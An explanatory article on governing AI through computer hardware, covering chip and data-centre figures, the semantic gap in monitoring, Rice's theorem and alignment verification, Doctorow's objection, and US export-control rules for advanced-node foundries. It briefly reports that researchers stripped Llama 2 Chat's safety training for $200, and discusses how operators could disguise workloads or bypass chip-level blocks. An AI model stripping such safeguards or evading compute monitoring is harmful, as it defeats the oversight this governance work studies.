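# Regulating AI through the layers of computer hardware: transistors, chips and data centres

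## How a computer is built in layers, from transistor to data centre

Hardware regulation of AI is the attempt to control artificial intelligence through the machines that run it. Current AI systems need enormous amounts of calculation. Specialised processors called AI chips do most of it, and operators install them by the thousand in data centres. The United States already restricts the export of such chips, and researchers have proposed further measures, such as chips that report or limit their own use. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI because it is physical. An authority can detect a large installation, keep chips from a particular buyer and measure how fast a chip runs, whereas data and algorithms are much harder to withhold.

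A hardware rule can apply to the size of a transistor, the speed of a chip, the number of chips in a cluster or the electricity supply of a building. Whether a government can regulate any one of these separately, and how far that would constrain the AI system running on the hardware, depends on how the parts fit together.

### Layers and interfaces

A layer is a level of a computing system that uses the level below it and serves the level above. The standard textbook *Structured Computer Organization* (Tanenbaum, 2021) presents a computer as a series of such layers, each of which can be understood separately. The number of layers is partly a convention. A teacher's notes on an earlier edition, *Structured Computer Organization, by Tanenbaum*, list six, from logic gates to programming languages, while the teaching chart *Computer organization* has ten, from electrons to web browsers.

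Abstraction separates the layers by hiding how each one works behind a fixed interface, which specifies the operations the layer above can use and the results they return. For example, a program that uses an "add two numbers" operation depends on getting the right sum, not on how the circuit finds it. According to *Levels and Abstractions*, a textbook chapter on computer systems, each abstraction keeps only the information that matters at the higher level, so little information passes between levels. A complete system at one level can then serve as a single component at the next.

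Engineers can redesign one layer without changing the others as long as the interface between them stays fixed. In IBM's System/360 of 1964, the classic example, the larger of the early models ran about twenty times as fast as the smallest and used different circuits, yet customers could move their programs from one to another. The same principle applies to AI chips. Barroso, Hölzle and Ranganathan (2018) observe in *The Datacenter as a Computer* that a data-centre operator can introduce new accelerators quickly because well-defined interfaces enclose them.

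An interface specifies the result of a calculation but not how long it takes. The teacher's notes on Tanenbaum also record his point that hardware and software are logically equivalent, since software can imitate a missing circuit, though usually more slowly. A rule that removes a fast circuit from a chip therefore makes a calculation slower and more expensive, but not impossible.

### The hardware, from the bottom up

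A transistor is an electrical switch. The voltage on its control terminal determines whether current can flow between the other two terminals. A few transistors form a logic gate, whose output depends on its inputs by a fixed rule. A high voltage stands for 1 and a low voltage for 0. A NAND gate, usually made of four transistors, outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. Designers can build every other logical operation from NAND gates.

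Gates form arithmetic units. An adder for two binary digits uses one gate to produce the sum digit and another to produce the carry. Chains of these adders sum longer numbers, and a multiplier is essentially a grid of gates that feeds a set of adders.

A core combines arithmetic units with registers, which are small and very fast stores for numbers, and control circuits that read instructions and carry them out. Manufacturers use the word loosely. In the H100, a data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU) from the American company NVIDIA, what NVIDIA calls a "CUDA core" is little more than one arithmetic unit for 32-bit numbers. The H100's closest equivalent to a core in the general sense is the streaming multiprocessor (SM), which contains 128 CUDA cores and four tensor cores. A tensor core is a larger arithmetic unit that multiplies whole blocks of numbers and adds up the results, the operation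 that neural networks use most.

The chip, or die, is the piece of silicon that carries the cores. According to NVIDIA's architecture whitepaper for the H100, the die has an area of 814 square millimetres and holds 80 billion transistors. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it using a process called 4N. The full design contains 144 SMs, but the H100 for large servers uses 132 and the original plug-in card 114, so a single die design yields products of different speeds. The server version's 132 SMs contain 16,896 CUDA cores and 528 tensor cores.

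A package joins the die to its memory. The H100 die sits beside five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold 80 gigabytes (GB) in total. Distance matters at this level because moving a number can take longer than multiplying it.

Eight H100s usually share one server with ordinary processors, which run the operating system and send work to the H100s. NVLink, NVIDIA's chip-to-chip connection, runs through switch chips on the board, so any two of the eight can exchange data at full speed. Servers are mounted in racks, and a switch in each rack connects its servers to other switches. This forms a cluster, which is a group of many chips joined by a fast network so that they can work on one task. With additional switches, NVLink can connect up to 32 servers, or 256 H100s. Connections beyond that use other kinds of network.

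The data centre is the building that houses the clusters, together with its power supply and cooling. Barroso, Hölzle and Ranganathan, all at Google, called their book *The Datacenter as a Computer* because large internet services do not run on any single server. The smallest unit that can run them is a cluster of hundreds or thousands of servers, so they regard that cluster as the computer. The description fits AI training at least as well as it fits web search.

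### The software on top, and one multiplication

The upper layers of the stack are software. The instruction set, which lists the operations a chip can carry out, is the boundary between hardware and software. The operating system controls the chip through a program called the driver. A framework, such as PyTorch, lets researchers describe a neural network in a few lines of code without writing instructions for the chip. The last layer is the model, a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, with a recipe for combining them with an input.

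Suppose a language model is producing the next word of a reply. One step is to multiply a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights by a list of 8,192 numbers that represent the text so far. This takes about 67 million multiplications. In one of them, the weight is 1.5 and the number from the list is 2.5.

In the framework, a matrix multiplication is one line of code. The framework chooses a ready-made routine for it, usually from a library that NVIDIA supplies, and the driver loads the routine onto the GPU. If the routine exists only in NVIDIA's intermediate instruction language, the driver first translates it into the instructions of the particular chip. This translation allows a program to run on GPUs developed after it was written.

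The GPU then divides the table into blocks and distributes them among its SMs. The weight 1.5 travels from the HBM through a 50-megabyte store that all the SMs share, then into a 256-kilobyte store inside one SM, and finally into a tensor core. There the multiplication becomes a matter of binary digits. A computer holds a non-integer number as a sign, an exponent and a string of digits, much like scientific notation:

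- 1.5 is 1.1 in binary, times 2 to the power 0.
- 2.5 is 1.01 in binary, times 2 to the power 1.

The circuit adds the exponents, 0 and 1, and multiplies the digit strings. To multiply 1.1 by 1.01, it shifts a copy of 1.1 two places to the right, giving 0.011, and adds this to the original 1.1 to get 1.111. The result is 1.111 times 2 to the power 1, or 3.75 in decimal. Gates carry out each step, and each gate is made of a few transistors that switch on or off.

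The result then passes back up through the layers. The tensor core adds 3.75, the product of 1.5 and 2.5, to a running total. After 8,192 such products, the total is one entry in the output, and the SM writes it to memory. The framework returns the list of outputs to the model's recipe, which passes it to the next step. After many more such products, the model has a probability for every possible next word. The transistors would have switched in the same way if 1.5 and 2.5 had come from a weather forecast. This causes the semantic gap between what can be observed at a lower layer and what a computation is for.

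The layers are less separate in practice than in theory, because programmers who want speed have to know something about the chip. Before the H100, NVIDIA's programming model could keep a group of tasks close together only if the group ran on a single SM. This was no longer the most efficient approach once chips had more than 100 SMs, so NVIDIA added a larger, optional grouping that spans several of them. A program that doesn't use it still produces correct results but may run more slowly.

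### The H100 and its successor in figures

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers, such as the multiplication above or the addition that followed it. The total work in a job is measured in FLOP, and speed is measured in FLOP per second. Chip speeds are usually given in teraFLOPS (TFLOPS), or trillions of operations per second. The two measures are easy to confuse because their abbreviations, FLOP and FLOPS, differ by one letter.

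NVIDIA's product page lists a speed of 1,979 TFLOPS for the H100 with 16-bit numbers, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut for tables in which enough of the weights are zero in a regular pattern. Speeds without sparsity are half as high, according to the H100 datasheet, which gives about 989 TFLOPS, or nearly 1.9 trillion operations per second for each tensor core. Real programs run slower than this peak.

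The newest NVIDIA generation, Rubin, entered full production in 2026. Most of the Rubin figures below come from NVIDIA's specifications for the rack that contains it. The manufacturing process and transistor count come from Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. All speeds are without sparsity.

| | H100 (server version) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | TSMC 4N | TSMC 3 nm |
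| Transistors | 80 billion on one die | 336 billion on two dies |
| Peak speed, 16-bit numbers | 989 TFLOPS | 4,000 TFLOPS |
| Peak speed, 8-bit numbers | 1,979 TFLOPS | 17,500 TFLOPS |
| Memory | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB per second | 19.2 TB per second |
| Chip-to-chip bandwidth (NVLink) | 0.9 TB per second | 3 TB per second |
| Power | up to 700 W per chip | about 2,500 W of site capacity per chip |
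| Usual unit | 8 in a server | 72 in a rack |

The two power figures are not directly comparable. NVIDIA plans for 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt (MW) site, but dividing the site's power by the number of GPUs includes power used by other equipment. The memory bandwidth is less certain than the table suggests, since Tom's Hardware reported 22 TB per second.

Analysts often convert other chips into H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one equivalent as the peak performance of one H100. The conversion depends on the number format. A Rubin GPU counts as about four H100s with 16-bit numbers and almost nine with 8-bit numbers. Neither ratio matches the gain in memory or in chip-to-chip bandwidth. The US export-control measure of chip speed, total processing performance (TPP), accounts for the format by multiplying operations per second by the bit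 length of the numbers.

Data centres, the top layer of the hardware stack, are commonly measured by their power capacity in megawatts. In November 2026 the largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) was New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic, with about 1,037 MW for computing equipment. Colossus 2 followed with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent to the computing equipment's power needs, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity. At NVIDIA's planning ratio, a 1,000 MW site would have room for 400,000 Rubin GPUs. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when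 it stood at roughly 80,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents.

### Why training needs many linked chips

Training sets a model's parameters from data. The chips run the model on a piece of text, compare its prediction with the actual next word, then calculate and apply a small correction to every parameter. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Inference runs the finished model to answer a request, without changing its parameters.

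A rough calculation shows how different the two loads are. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In inference each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. Working out the corrections costs about twice as much again, so training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

training work ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

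For a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text, this comes to 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One H100 running at peak speed would need about 135 years. Ten thousand would need about five days at peak speed, and a few times longer in practice. The largest models require far more computation. Heim and colleagues mention 10²⁶ operations as an example of a regulatory threshold. One H100 would need about 3,200 years to perform that many, while a 100 MW site full of Rubin GPUs could do it in about a week at peak speed.

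Training also requires many chips because of the memory it uses. During training, the system must store the parameters, the corrections and a record of earlier corrections. A common recipe uses about 16 bytes per parameter, so the 70-billion-parameter model needs 1.1 terabytes, the memory of fourteen H100s, not counting intermediate results.

Each group of these chips processes different text, and all the groups must combine their corrections before the next step. At two bytes each, the corrections for 70 billion parameters amount to 140 GB. An H100 can send that much in about a third of a second over its NVLink connection, but needs over two seconds over PCIe, the standard server connection. A training run may repeat the exchange hundreds of thousands of times. Engineers reduce the delay by dividing the data among chips and by sending some of it while calculation continues, but slow links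 still leave expensive chips idle. Distance has the same effect on a larger scale. Barroso and colleagues found the connections between data centres so much worse than those inside one that programmers treated separate sites as separate computers. They were writing about web services in 2018, but the gap in connection quality is a large part of why developers concentrate training in a few very large sites.

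Inference is much less demanding than training. The same model's parameters take up 140 GB at 16 bits each. NVIDIA sells a pair of linked H100 cards with 188 GB for models of about this size, and at 8 bits per parameter the model just fits on one ordinary H100. An operator with more users can run more copies of the model, which need no fast link between them because they have no corrections to exchange. The copies do need a connection to the users. Heim and colleagues point out that inference clusters have constant internet traffic, while training clusters typically read data stored on site.

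Peak speed is also a poor guide to inference speed. To produce one token, the pair of cards must perform 140 billion operations, which would take less than a tenth of a millisecond at peak. The cards must also read all 140 GB of parameters from memory, which takes about 18 milliseconds at their joint bandwidth of 7.8 TB per second. The arithmetic units are idle for nearly all of that time. Operators reduce this idle time by processing many requests together, so that one reading of the parameters serves them all, but memory bandwidth remains as important as FLOP per second.

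Inference can still require many chips. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 GB even at 4 bits per parameter, which nearly fills two Rubin GPUs and leaves little room for the text of long conversations. NVIDIA markets its 72-GPU rack for models of that size. A company with millions of users may need as many chips for inference as for training, but it can spread the inference chips over many places, unlike those used for training.

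### Who makes what

A few companies dominate each layer, and Heim and colleagues note that there is often just one at several steps of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon for the most advanced chips. TSMC fabricates both the H100 and Rubin. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's HBM. NVIDIA leads in chip design. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports on a database of chip sales that also covers Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei, with a total equivalent to 15 million H100s as of January 2026. Google and Amazon are also cloud companies, which rent out computing power. They and Microsoft dominated that market outside China in February 2024, according to the University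 of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence*, a news release about the report by Heim and colleagues. A data centre's owner and user can be different companies. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 site and its competitor Anthropic as the user.

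## Choosing the layer to regulate

A regulator who wants to constrain AI through hardware must first decide what the rule will apply to. The candidates include the machines that print transistors, the finished chips, the links between chips, the buildings and the accounts of customers who rent computing power. Six criteria help to compare them:

- Counting: whether an authority can find the thing and measure how much of it someone has.
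- Withholding: whether the authority can keep it from a particular user.
- Suppliers: how few firms make or provide it, since a rule for three companies is easier to enforce than a rule for three thousand.
- Information: how much the layer reveals about what people are using the machines for.
- Innocent uses: how much harmless work the rule would obstruct.
- Speed: how soon the rule would change what anyone can compute.

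### The case for regulating computing power

Heim and colleagues' argument that hardware is easier to govern than data or algorithms summarises a much longer report, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The report compares the inputs to AI by whether an authority can detect them, exclude people from them and quantify them, and by whether their supply chains are concentrated in a few firms. Computing power rates high on all four properties, while data, algorithms and human talent don't rate high on any. Finished models rate low for detection and quantification, although few firms can produce the leading ones.

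Detection works because AI clusters are large. By the report's calculation, 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 MW, not counting networking, storage and cooling. A site of that size needs permits and a grid connection, and most such buildings are easy to identify from above. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding a building doesn't reveal which AI models it hosts, because most data centres also run other work.

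Access to chips can be restricted because only one person at a time can use a chip's capacity, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect everyone else. Neither is true of a published algorithm, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Quantifiability is the simplest of the four properties, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth.

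The evidence on market concentration is the most likely to become outdated. According to the report, TSMC had about 90 percent of contract manufacturing at 10 nanometres and below in 2020, and NVIDIA had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs. Google and Amazon now have their own AI chips, so the design layer could become less concentrated within a few years. Concentration in lithography is more stable, because a rival to ASML would have to repeat decades of development.

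These ratings are judgements made by people with interests of their own. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and they say it is healthy to suspect bias towards AI developers. The ratings also describe computing power in bulk, such as ten thousand H100s, which are hard to hide. A single plug-in card is easier to hide because it fits in a suitcase.

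### The semantic gap

Hardware does worst on the information criterion because voltages, instructions and network traffic don't show what a computation is for, a problem called the semantic gap.

The term "semantic gap" comes from computer security. Cloud companies often run several customers' systems on one physical machine, each inside a virtual machine, which is a software imitation of a computer. Security software can monitor a virtual machine from the layer below. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) describes a mismatch between the low-level machine state that the monitor observes and the operating system concepts, such as files and running programs, that the security policy refers to. *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (2025) explains that the monitor's layer contains only the zeros and ones of raw memory, from which developers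 have to reconstruct everything else.

Security researchers have narrowed this gap, but *SoK*, a survey by Jain, Baig and colleagues of the first twelve years of work on the problem, found that much of the progress came from trusting the operating system that the monitor was supposed to check. An AI regulator could take the same shortcut by reading reports from the operator's own software. This is the simplest way to learn what a cluster is doing, but the reports are only as reliable as the operator.

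A small example shows why the hardware alone can't settle the matter. Suppose a chip multiplies a table of four numbers by a list of two:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 × 10 | − 0.8 × 5 | = 2 |
| 0.8 × 10 | + 0.6 × 5 | = 11 |

In a game, this calculation rotates the corner of an object by about 53 degrees, from (10, 5) to (2, 11). In a weather model, 10 and 5 could be the strengths of two waves in the atmosphere, and 2 and 11 their combined effect at two places on the map. In a language model, the table would hold weights and the list would represent part of a text. The circuits do the same work in each case. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explains that this overlap arose because manufacturers designed GPUs for graphics and later developed them into highly parallel machines for the matrix calculations used in deep learning and science.

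A rule on a low layer therefore affects everything above it, and the less specialised the layer, the more the rule affects. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 percent of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips. A rule on every advanced chip factory would have affected at least 99 other chips for each AI chip. A rule on the AI chips themselves could have avoided affecting those other chips, though it would still have affected scientists who use the same products as AI developers. AI's share has probably grown since 2022, given the pace of data-centre construction, but a rule on factories would still affect more non-AI chips than a rule on AI chips.

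A rule on a high layer can be much more precise. A ban on one dangerous model would target exactly what worries the regulator without affecting weather forecasters. But people can switch to substitutes. If a government banned PyTorch, developers would use another framework. If a cloud company closed an account, the customer could try a competitor. Safety measures inside a model are just as easy to remove once its weights are public. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

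Both problems follow from abstraction. A low layer serves all programs without distinguishing among them, and any component with the right interface can replace a banned one. Substitution is also a risk at low layers, but it takes far longer. A programmer can replace a framework in weeks, whereas nobody outside ASML can yet supply an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine.

### Universality: what a slower machine can do

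The theory of computation provides a more basic objection to hardware rules. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a universal machine, which can run any program that any other computing machine can, given enough memory. Ordinary computers come close to this ideal because disks can extend their memory. An old laptop could in principle do every calculation needed to train a leading AI model and arrive at the same weights.

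A speed limit on general-purpose hardware therefore only adds time and cost, and the size of that effect follows from a simple formula:

training time ≈ total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

In their cost estimate, Sastry and colleagues assume that an H100 rents for about $5.60 per hour and runs at 30 percent utilisation, the fraction of peak speed achieved in practice. At those rates, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 94 million chip-hours and costs about $520 million. Ten thousand H100s would finish it in about 13 months. If a rule limited the developer to chips one tenth as fast at the same hourly price, finishing in the same time would take 100,000 chips and cost about $5.2 billion.

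A cost of that size excludes most people, but not a determined government. Sastry and colleagues concede that nothing fundamental prevents someone from training a model on many linked gaming GPUs. They think the lower utilisation caused by slower links might not deter a motivated actor.

Delaying a developer is useful in itself when the leaders keep advancing. According to the same report, the computation used to train notable models doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023. At that pace, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power is about 20 months behind them in the size of its training runs. Waiting for better chips to make up the tenfold difference would take roughly seven to eight years, because performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years. More efficient algorithms shorten both delays.

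Whether slowness matters also depends on the task. A chatbot that takes a day to reply is useless, but someone who wants a single answer, such as the structure of one protein, can wait that long. Sastry and colleagues note that a user can get useful protein predictions from just a few runs of a trained model. Limits on speed are therefore much better at constraining large training runs and services with many users than at preventing occasional use of a small model.

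### Rice's theorem: what an inspector can't test

If hardware limits can't exclude a particular program, a regulator might try to inspect programs instead. Rice's theorem, which the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits this approach. It shows that no general test can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which all programs have or none do.

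*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the proof, which relies on Turing's halting problem. Turing showed that no method can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose an inspector had a perfect test for programs that produce a working language model. Take any program A, and write a new program that first runs A and then, if A stops, trains a language model. The new program produces a language model exactly when A stops, so the inspector could find out whether A stops by testing the new program. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the perfect test can't exist. The same construction works for any other non-trivial property, including "designs a pathogen" or "obeys its user".

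Some researchers draw bleak conclusions from this. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) points out that formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program is correct, works only for highly restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains. It concludes that such methods would be useless for containing a superintelligence. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) also start from Rice's theorem, but they recommend that developers build alignment into the model's architecture, together with a guarantee that the model always stops, because nobody can test an arbitrary model for alignment afterwards.

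Rice's theorem limits an inspector of data centres much less, because it applies only to a test that is never wrong. An inspector can use a test that is usually right and investigate the doubtful cases. For example, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports 97 percent accuracy in distinguishing training, inference and non-AI work from the power draw of a single NVIDIA H200.

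The theorem also concerns everything a program might do, on any input and with unlimited time, but many rules need only a fact about one job on one machine. For example, an operator can find out whether a training run exceeds 10²⁶ operations without understanding the program, by counting the operations as they happen and stopping the run at the limit.

Cooperation makes inspection easier still. An authority can require companies to write programs in a restricted form that a checker can handle, or to supply a proof or a record of the work along with the program. It can then approve only the programs that pass. Some harmless programs will fail, but Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a test whose only errors are of this kind. Melo and colleagues' proposal is a version of this approach, since it replaces arbitrary programs with a class whose properties are known in advance. Users lose some of the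 freedom of a general-purpose machine.

In practice, an uncooperative operator can still disguise one kind of work as another, and the categories themselves may blur. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the boundary between training and inference may stop being reliable as fine-tuning becomes more powerful and developers put more computation into inference. A rule that depends on telling the two apart could therefore fail long before Rice's theorem became relevant.

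### Doctorow's objection and the reply from scale

The best-known argument against controlling computers comes from experience with copyright. In his talk *The Coming War on General Computation*, Doctorow (2011) says that lawmakers judge a technical rule by whether it will work and what else it will damage. Nobody would regulate wheels to stop bank robbers, because nobody can make a wheel that works for everyone except robbers. A ban on hands-free phones in cars is different, because cars still work without them.

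Doctorow compares the computer to a wheel, but says lawmakers treat it like a car, with programs as removable features. No one knows how to build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the ones someone dislikes. The restricted "appliances" that companies sell are complete computers with added software that stops owners from running certain programs. He expects every attempt to control computers to end in hidden software of this kind, and every attempt to control the network to end in surveillance and censorship. Williamson (2012), in *Cory Doctorow at 28c3*, a summary for the Software Freedom Law Center, describes this as a danger to personal liberty.

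Doctorow's evidence is the history of copy protection. Publishers encrypted their files, but then had to hide the keys inside the program that played the files. Users found the keys and shared them, so publishers sought laws against sharing them. Once one skilled person had broken a system, anyone could download the result. Sony even shipped six million music CDs with hidden software that stopped programs trying to read the songs, but copying still became easier.

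Pirating music takes only an ordinary computer, but training a frontier AI model takes thousands of chips with circuits made for multiplying matrices, fast links between them and a building with the power supply of a town. A regulator can therefore restrict this equipment without restricting ordinary computers. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding consumer hardware and small-scale AI from the rules. This also addresses much of the concern about liberty, because a company with 10,000 AI chips has a weaker claim to privacy than a person with a laptop.

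Doctorow's argument holds for rules that require hardware to recognise a forbidden program, but not for limits on how much computing power someone can assemble. But those limits fail when a dangerous model can be trained with little computing power. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, exceeded human performance in its field with fewer than 10²³ training operations, about a hundredth of GPT-4's total. A hardware limit low enough to prevent a harmful model of that size would also prevent many harmless ones. The limits also become less effective as ordinary hardware improves.

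Doctorow's argument is stronger when applied to chips that block certain kinds of work. Sastry and colleagues themselves accept that no mechanism separates "good AI" from "bad AI". Such a chip is still a full computer, and its owner has a reason to disable the block. Whether the block holds depends largely on how easily others can copy one person's bypass. If the restriction is in software, a single expert can publish a bypass for others to use, as happened with copy protection. But if a bypass requires laboratory work on each chip, unlocking ten thousand chips means doing that work ten thousand times.

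Doctorow illustrates the distinction with radio regulation. Regulators used to assume that a radio's properties were fixed at the factory. But a new program can turn a software-defined radio from a baby monitor into an air-traffic transmitter, so approving the device at the factory no longer guarantees how it will behave. New software can likewise change a limit set in a chip's firmware, but it can't add a circuit that the chip lacks.

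### Comparing the layers

The layers differ most in how quickly regulating them takes effect. A ban on new lithography machines leaves existing factories running, so it may take years to reduce the supply of chips. A ban on chip sales affects the next purchase, but not the chips already in use. Sastry and colleagues point out that a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time. The quickest measures tend to be the easiest to get around, because a customer can rent elsewhere within days but can't build a chip factory even given years.

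The ratings below apply the six criteria to each layer. They are judgements based on the evidence above, because Sastry and colleagues rated computing power only as a whole.

| Layer | Counting | Withholding | Suppliers | Information about use | Innocent uses affected | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors and the machines that print them | Easy for machines | Easy | One for the most advanced lithography | Almost none | Very many, including phones | Years |
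| AI chips | Easy at first sale, harder after resale | Easy before sale | A few | Little | Many, including science | Months, for new purchases |
| Links between chips | Moderate | Moderate, with slower substitutes | A few | Some, about the size of jobs | Fewer, mainly large scientific jobs | Months for new equipment, longer for new designs |
| Data centres | Easy for large sites | Moderate | Many owners, a few very large | Scale, and type of work with measurement | Depends on the site's customers | Years for construction, days for a shutdown |
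| Cloud accounts | Easy with the provider's records | Easy, but customers can switch | A few large firms | Customer and quantity | Few | Hours or days |
| Models and software | Hard | Hard after publication | Few at the frontier, many below it | Most | Fewest | Immediate for services, very slow for copies |

A government can regulate each layer separately. The interfaces that let engineers work on one layer at a time also let regulators write rules for one layer at a time, so a regulator can limit chip speed without understanding transistors or language models. But a rule on one layer also affects the layers above it. A rule on transistors changes every chip that depends on them, and a rule on chips changes what every data centre can do.

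Regulating a single layer is not enough to limit a large AI system. A rule on transistors or chips reduces the speed of each chip, a limit on sales reduces the number of chips, and a limit on links reduces utilisation. Training time depends on all three, so a developer can make up for a loss in one with a gain in another. If a rule halves the speed of each chip, twice as many chips restore the original training time, provided that the links between them keep up. A government that wants to limit total computing power therefore has to control both the speed of the chips and the number that anyone can connect. It would still need other laws for small models and for copies of large ones already in circulation.

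## Restricting transistors and the factories that make them

A single AI chip contains tens of billions of transistors, so a government can't license them one at a time. US law instead restricts transistors through the few companies that make advanced ones, and through the machines and software those companies need. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. Its equipment controls aim to keep Chinese factories from making advanced chips. Its rules for factories elsewhere, above all TSMC's, aim to keep them from making AI chips for buyers the United States has barred. Both sets of rules depend on a definition of "advanced".

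### What counts as an advanced node

A node is a generation of manufacturing process. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the current US definition of an advanced-node chip. A logic chip, meaning one that calculates rather than stores data, qualifies if either its transistors are non-planar or its process belongs to the 16/14-nanometre class or a smaller one. Separate tests cover memory chips.

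In a planar transistor, the channel that carries the current lies flat in the silicon, and the gate, which controls the current, sits on top. In the most common non-planar design, the FinFET, the channel stands up as a thin fin and the gate wraps around three sides of it. This lets the gate shut off the current more completely, so engineers can shrink the transistor without losing too much power to leakage. Shape is a good legal test because an inspector can see it under an electron microscope, and a company can't change the result by renaming its process.

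The nanometre figure is harder to check because it isn't a measurement. Until the 1990s a node's name roughly matched a real dimension, such as gate length. Manufacturers kept reducing the number with each generation even when the dimensions no longer shrank at the same rate. In processes sold as 7-nanometre, neighbouring gates are more than 50 nanometres apart and the finest wires about 40. BIS therefore defines the 16/14-nanometre class by a chart in an industry document, the 2016 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems. Other US rules treat node names more literally. The definition of a *Legacy semiconductor* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, equates the 28-nanometre generation with a gate length of 28 nanometres or more in planar transistors.

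Outsiders can disagree about which class a process belongs to. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has a process called N+3. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes it as 7-nanometre-class, while *SMIC, fason çip üretiminde TSMC ve Samsung’un ardından üçüncü sırada*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit, puts it in the 5-nanometre class. The difference has no legal effect here, since both are well below 16 nanometres.

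BIS has also tried replacing a name with measurements. In 2022 it defined advanced DRAM, which is stacked to make HBM, as memory with an "18 nm half-pitch" or less. In December 2024 it substituted figures from the industry roadmap, including a memory cell area of less than 0.0019 square micrometres. But the roadmap described a theoretical model, and the cells in real 18-nanometre chips were larger, so the rule missed some factories that BIS had meant to cover. Six weeks later BIS raised the limit to 0.0026 square micrometres.

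### The foundry presumption

A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. It knows which process it is using but may not know how fast the finished chip will be. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found that customers could misrepresent performance, that contracts could forbid a foundry to analyse the design file, and that the file might not show how the chip would perform. Since 2023 BIS had told foundries to investigate any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but it later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed its performance limits. A customer could also order dies with just under 50 billion transistors each and have another company combine them in one package.

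The rule of January 2025 puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer:

1. The foundry checks its own process. If the process is in the 16/14-nanometre class or below, or the transistors are non-planar, the rule applies.
2. BIS then presumes that the chip belongs to category 3A090.a, which covers the most powerful AI chips, and that its designer intends it for data centres.
3. The foundry, or the company that packages the chip, can rebut the presumption in one of three ways.
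4. If it can't, it needs every licence that an AI chip of that category would need.

These are the three rebuttals:

- An "approved" or "authorized" designer supplies a datasheet or other statement showing that the chip is below the performance limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself and attests that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. It must do the packaging outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.
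- A packaging company on a BIS list makes the same attestation.

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. BIS gave no figure for 2028.

An approved designer is a company that the US government has vetted. The first list had 33 names, including NVIDIA, AMD, Apple, Intel and Google's parent company Alphabet. Authorization is a lighter, temporary status. An authorized designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or in a country from either of two groups of US partners, and it must have no location or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. It must also give the foundry information about itself and its chips, which the foundry passes to BIS every quarter. The foundry's vetting form includes questions such as whether a freight forwarder is the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. Since 13 April 2026,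 a designer has had to apply for approved status to be authorized, and the authorization lapses 180 days after the application.

The foundry estimates the transistor count by multiplying the maximum density its process allows by the area of each advanced-node die in the package, then adding the results. If a process can fit 130 million transistors into a square millimetre, a 250-square-millimetre die counts as 32.5 billion, even if the designer used only 24 billion. In close cases, the foundry can use standard design software to count the transistors in the chip's design file.

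### Three chips and one threshold

The figures that manufacturers publish for three well-known products show how little a transistor count reveals about use.

| Chip | Main use | Transistors | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 | Gaming | 45.6 billion | No |
| NVIDIA H100 | AI in data centres | 80 billion | Yes |
| Apple M3 Max | Laptops | 92 billion | No |

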